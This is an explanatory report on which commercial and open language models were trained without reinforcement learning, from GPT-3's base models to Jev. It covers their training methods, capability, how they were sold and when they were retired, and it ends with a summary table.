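OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, through an interface it now calls the Completions API. The customer's software sent text and the model continued it. OpenAI's 2023 post *GPT-4 API general availability* lists the original models as ada, babbage, curie and davinci, all of them base models. Davinci, the full GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was the most capable language model on sale in 2020. RLHF chatbots did not exist yet, so GPT-3 could not have inherited any behavior from them.

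It is harder to judge whether OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a predictor. OpenAI presented it as a general tool for working with text, but customers had to use it as a predictor because all it did was predict how a text would continue. To get a French translation, a customer might write three English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a fourth English sentence on its own. The model would supply the French because that was the most likely continuation. This is a simple case of the technique that Hubinger and colleagues study in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

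Customers could also request token probabilities, so GPT-3 passes the offer test in substance, though OpenAI was selling the text and treated the probabilities as an extra. OpenAI's chat interface, released in March 2023, did not provide them at first, and the 2023 post lists log probabilities among the gaps still to close.

When that post was published, the chat interface was a few months old and accounted for 97% of GPT usage through OpenAI's API. The remaining 3% was split between the base models and instruction-tuned models that used the older interface. OpenAI retired the original base models on January 4, 2024, to invest in chat and make better use of its computing capacity. It had also found that structured prompts often gave better results, and that separating users' text from instructions made prompt injection less likely. In a prompt injection attack, text supplied to the model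 contains hidden commands.

The 97% figure is strong evidence that developers preferred chat models to the models left on the older interface, but weaker evidence that they preferred them to predictors in general. The chat models were newer and more capable than the GPT-3 base models, so customers were choosing between generations as well as training methods. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have had to sell a base version of GPT-4 alongside the chat version, which it never did for ordinary customers.

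### The text-davinci-002 mix-up

OpenAI announced its instruction-following models in January 2022, and its InstructGPT paper described training them with RLHF. Many people therefore assumed that text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model OpenAI sold that year, was also trained with RLHF. In October 2022, OpenAI published a model index for researchers that listed a different training method for text-davinci-002.

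According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the index listed text-davinci-002 under "FeedME". This was OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. But the next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF, using an RL algorithm called PPO.

The mistake had already affected people's research. An earlier post had blamed RLHF for "mode collapse" in text-davinci-002, the tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. The update corrected this, and its author concluded that they should have been less certain given such partial information. The mode collapse was real, so a behaviour people associated with RLHF had appeared in a model apparently trained without it, which is another reason not to infer a model's training method from its behaviour.

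People still disagree about how far OpenAI was to blame. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* records an allegation that the company lied, or was at least extremely misleading, for the ten months before the index came out. One participant replies that OpenAI told no explicit lie, but agrees that a reader could easily get the wrong idea and that OpenAI as an organisation did little to correct it. People assumed RL where there was none, which is the opposite of the mistake they might make about a model labelled "non-reasoning".

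FeedME is also closer to RL than the words "supervised fine-tuning" suggest. Suppose a model $\pi$ writes answers $y$, and $r(y)$ is 1 for an answer rated 7 out of 7 and 0 for any other. RL would follow the gradient of the expected reward, which is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \,\big|\, r(y) = 1\big],$$

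where $a$ is the share of answers that get the top rating. Apart from the factor $a$, the right-hand side is the gradient for imitating the top-rated answers. If the model itself wrote those answers, the first step of fine-tuning on them goes in the same direction as a step of RL. After that the methods separate, because fine-tuning goes back over the same answers while RL collects new ones. If a different model wrote them, the equation doesn't apply.

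Text-davinci-002 only just passes the RL test under the narrow definition. Whether it passes the inheritance test depends on which models wrote the top-rated answers, which the description of FeedME doesn't specify. If an RLHF-trained InstructGPT model wrote some of them, text-davinci-002 learned from RL indirectly. It was among the strongest models of its day, but it fails the offer test because OpenAI sold it to follow instructions.

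OpenAI retired text-davinci-002 together with the original base models. It told customers to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it described as trained similarly to text-davinci-003. Customers who did so presumably went from a model trained without RLHF to one trained with it, and they couldn't have learned this from the names.

### OpenAI's later base models

OpenAI replaced the four original base models with two new ones, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Software that used the old models needed a replacement, and customers who had fine-tuned the old models needed a new base model to fine-tune.

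OpenAI describes such models as "not trained with instruction following" on its product page for *davinci-002*, the larger model. Their training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so they very probably pass the inheritance test as well as the RL test.

These models clearly fail on capability. OpenAI rated davinci-002's intelligence "Low" and told most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. It also cost $2.00 per million input tokens, while GPT-4o mini, a much better model for most purposes, cost $0.15.

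In its model catalogue entry *Davinci-002*, Microsoft offered the model for both direct use and fine-tuning but said that customers mainly fine-tuned it. Most customers were therefore buying a starting point for their own model. A fine-tuned davinci-002 could still be a predictor, for example if a company trained it to estimate which customers would cancel, but the company would have made that predictor from OpenAI's model.

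OpenAI ended that main use first, stopping new fine-tuning of both models on October 28, 2024, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Davinci-002 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist*. Eleven months later OpenAI announced that it would shut the models down, and its *Deprecations* page gives the reason as "declining usage". Usage was bound to decline once nobody could start a new fine-tuning project, so we can infer little from the decline about demand for a better base model.

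The shutdown date was September 28, 2026, or October 23 for fine-tuned versions. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having happened on schedule. The suggested replacements, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini, are not base models.

### Mistral Small 3

Mistral Small 3, a fast commercial chat model trained without RL, is the closest match to what a newcomer might think "non-reasoning" means. Mistral released it on January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) states that the model "is neither trained with RL nor synthetic data".

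The model has 24 billion parameters and far fewer layers than its competitors, so it produces each token faster. Mistral reported a speed of 150 tokens per second and a score of over 81% on MMLU. It said the chat version performed as well as Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost three times the size, and ran more than three times as fast on the same hardware. An outside company had people compare the model's answers with those of other models on more than a thousand prompts. Mistral said the model was for "the '80%' of generative AI tasks" that need good language skills and quick replies.

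Mistral said the model was "earlier in the model production pipeline" than R1 and would make a good base for adding reasoning. It described a useful but unfinished model, and did not present the absence of RL as a benefit to customers.

The statement's scope is not entirely clear. Mistral released a base version and an instruct version together, and made the statement about "Mistral Small 3" as a whole, so it seems to apply to both. But the statement doesn't mention DPO, which some researchers don't count as RL. Mistral used an online form of DPO for its Ministral 3 models later in the year.

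The part about synthetic data is just as unusual. If it holds for the instruct version, people rather than models must have written the example answers. The model would then also pass the inheritance test, unlike the SFT-only reasoning models described so far. It may still have picked up some chatbot text from web pages, as DeepSeek-V3's base model did.

Mistral Small 3 was strong for its size but not near the best of its time, since o1 and R1 were available. It also fails the offer test, because the product was an assistant. Mistral sold it on its own platform and suggested using it for virtual assistants, for calling software functions, and as a base for specialist models in law or medicine. Mistral also suggested one prediction task, fraud detection for financial companies.

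Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.0* states that the company retired the model on November 30, 2025, ten months after its release, and names Mistral Small 4 as the replacement, but gives no reason for the retirement. Companies routinely replace older models with newer ones, so the retirement is not evidence that customers objected to the lack of RL.

The retirement notice doesn't describe how Mistral trained Small 4. After Ministral 3, a return to training without RL would be surprising.

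Mistral had also sold Small 3 as mistral-small-latest. Names like this normally refer to the newest release, so a customer who used this one would have stopped using an RL-free model sometime in 2025 or 2026 without changing any code.

### Hermes 4

Hermes 4 shows how much a developer can now do with SFT alone. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of hybrid models from the American company Nous Research, with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

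The report does not explicitly say that Nous used no RL. But it gives the learning rate, number of training steps and GPU hours for SFT, and describes no RL stage. It would be strange for such a detailed report to omit an RL run large enough to matter. Nous started the 14B model from a Qwen3 base model and the other two from Llama 3.1, but the report does not specify whether it used the base version of Llama. If Nous started from Meta's chat version, those two models would also carry over Meta's post-training.

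Nous did use software built for RL. Its program Atropos manages environments in which a model attempts tasks and gets scored. For Hermes 4, Nous used Atropos with about a thousand automatic checkers to select training examples. Models attempted the tasks, and Nous trained Hermes 4 to imitate the attempts that passed. One set of 70,000 examples came from larger models and from DeepHermes, an earlier Nous model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning traces and answers for other tasks.

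So rewards shaped Hermes 4 even though it was not itself trained with RL. The equation for FeedME does not apply, because other models wrote the successful answers. Like Phi-4-reasoning, Hermes 4 passes the RL test but fails the inheritance test.

Nous also used imitation to control the length of its model's reasoning, whereas Moonshot and Thinking Machines used penalties during RL. On LiveCodeBench, the 14B model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 40,960 tokens in 60% of its attempts. Nous had the model write long reasoning traces, inserted a closing tag after 30,000 tokens, and fine-tuned it on little more than that tag. This taught the model when to stop without training it again on its own reasoning. The share of attempts that reached the limit fell to 0.1%, and the score rose from 28.6 to 42.5.

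Teknium and colleagues call the models comparable to frontier systems, but the small one scored well below Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. It reached 55.4% after this second round of fine-tuning, while Qwen3-8B reached 74.4% after on-policy distillation. Each team ran its own tests, so the gap is approximate.

Nous published the weights to support open research and described Hermes 4 as a set of "neutrally-aligned generalist models". The models are assistants, and much of their training consisted of imitating R1, so they are far from neutral predictors of human text.

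### Trinity-Large-TrueBase

Developers still release base models, mostly as free downloads. One of the largest recent examples comes from the American company Arcee AI, which trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens and released three versions of it in early 2026. One of these, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, is a copy of the model saved after the first 10 trillion tokens. It has 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token, and has had no instruction data, RLHF or other post-training.

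In *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI explains that it released the model because most "base" releases have some instruction data mixed in, and researchers need a real baseline to see what a model learns from pretraining alone. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* adds that companies in heavily regulated industries could audit such a model and align it themselves.

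The name "base" is therefore about as unreliable as "non-reasoning". Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the version trained on all 17 trillion tokens, also predates any instruction tuning or RL, but only TrueBase comes with a promise that it was trained on no instruction data.

TrueBase does less well on inheritance. Arcee's data supplier had models rephrase existing material to generate more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full training set. TrueBase was not trained on the 7 trillion tokens in the later phases. If Arcee used everything its supplier made, TrueBase would have trained on more than a trillion synthetic tokens even if those phases were entirely synthetic, and on nearly 5 trillion if the synthetic text was spread evenly across the training set.

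Arcee does not name the models that did the rephrasing. Developers usually give such work to post-trained models, so TrueBase is probably a non-RL model that learned a good deal from RL-trained ones. But rephrasing keeps most of a page's content, so TrueBase likely learned less from those models than Hermes 4 did from R1's traces.

Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, called the checkpoint one of the best base models in the world, but it is weaker than finished products at some tasks. It scored 48% on MATH500, while Google's Gemma 3, with a fifteenth of the parameters, scored 89% on the similar MATH benchmark. Much of that difference is due to post-training, so any base model would struggle to pass the capability test on benchmarks like these. Measuring how well it predicts text would be a fairer test, but customers have not been buying models on that basis.

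Arcee offered TrueBase for download, not as a paid service. It directed people who wanted a hosted model to Trinity-Large-Preview, which was free for a time on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many companies' models. If a host rents out TrueBase, that would meet only half of the offer test, since Arcee says the model is for research and further training.

The Preview model cannot count as an SFT-only model because it may already have had some RL. Arcee calls it a non-reasoning model with particularly light post-training, and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* lists only instruction tuning, on 20 billion tokens. But the TrueBase page describes Preview as "undergoing active RL", and the launch post compares it with other companies' long RL runs. Arcee may have meant that RL was still to come or that some had already taken place.

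### Jev

Jev is a commercial product built solely to return probabilities, and its maker, the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI, trained it with RL. The company released Jev in early access in mid-September 2026. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI.

Jev answers questions in a fixed format and writes no text. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains that a customer's software sends it the questions along with information, such as an email. A "Choice" question asks for one option from a list, a "Score" question for a rating on a scale, and a "Noul" question for the probability that a statement is true. A support system might ask whether the sender of an email wants a refund, get back a probability of 0.93, and pass the case to ordinary code that checks the refund rules.

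Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. He calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" (RLCD).

TypeSafe has published little about how RLCD works. In a conference talk before the launch, summarised in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Almeida said RLCD was not a form of RLVR. He described the target as calibrated decisions rather than human preference or verifiable correctness. He did not say when in the process the model gets its rewards.

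The missing details affect how much the name means. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that Jev gives to the right option, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. The developer can then calculate the gradient of the reward directly, without sampling answers from the model, and it is the same gradient as in ordinary supervised training on the right answers. RL of this kind would differ from pretraining far more in its data than in its incentives.

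If Jev instead picks an option and is rewarded for how that choice affects some larger task, RLCD would be RL in the full sense. TypeSafe's public descriptions fit either version. Jev fails the RL test by the company's own account, but a researcher worried about models trained on the results of their actions would want to know which version is correct. TypeSafe also has not disclosed whether it used other models' outputs, so it is unknown whether Jev passes the inheritance test.

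Almeida claims that Jev matches other language models on the quick judgements it is built for, and some outside evidence supports this. The recruitment company Jack & Jill uses Jev to narrow 6,000 candidates for each job to 2,000, which a second model examines more closely. AI Engineer reports a test on 150 jobs in which Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The difference was not statistically significant, but the token cost fell by 88%.

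Almeida's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is too strong. The Chinese technology writer 鹭羽 (2026), in *输出token永久免费！Jev爆火后，开源版也跟着火了*, notes that Jev cannot invent an option D when the customer offers A, B and C, but can still choose B when the answer is A. The same article describes a developer's chess match in which Jev moved much faster than the language model GLM 5.3 but was checkmated in 29 moves. Jev therefore performs close to the best models only on a narrow range of tasks.

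Jev's popularity has already led to an imitation, an open model called Nimble. Its developers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of nearly identical texts in which one changed fact reverses the right answer. This raised the model's agreement with the reference answers from 66% to 90%, compared with 93% for Jev. This kind of fine-tuning may involve no RL, but the name Qwen3.5-9B normally refers to a finished chat model. If that is the version they used, Nimble started from weights that Alibaba had already post-trained.

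In the same talk, Almeida estimated that roughly 100% of language model use is of models trained with RLHF, "as far as I can tell". He has a product to sell against those models, and the figure is a guess rather than a measurement. The candidates here give little reason to dispute it for 2026:

| Model | No RL | No RL-trained teacher | Near the best of its time | Offered as a predictor | Status |
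|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base models (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In effect | Retired January 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | Yes, narrowly | Unknown | Yes | No | Retired January 2024 |
| davinci-002 and babbage-002 (2023) | Yes | Very probably | No | Partly; mainly for fine-tuning | Shutdown due September 2026 |
| Mistral Small 3 (2025) | Yes; DPO possible | Yes, apart from stray web text | No, but strong for its size | No | Retired November 2025 |
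| Hermes 4 (2025) | None described | No | Disputable | No | Free download |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase (2026) | Yes | Probably not | Only among base models | No | Free download |
| Jev (2026) | No | Unknown | On quick judgements only | Yes | On sale in early access |
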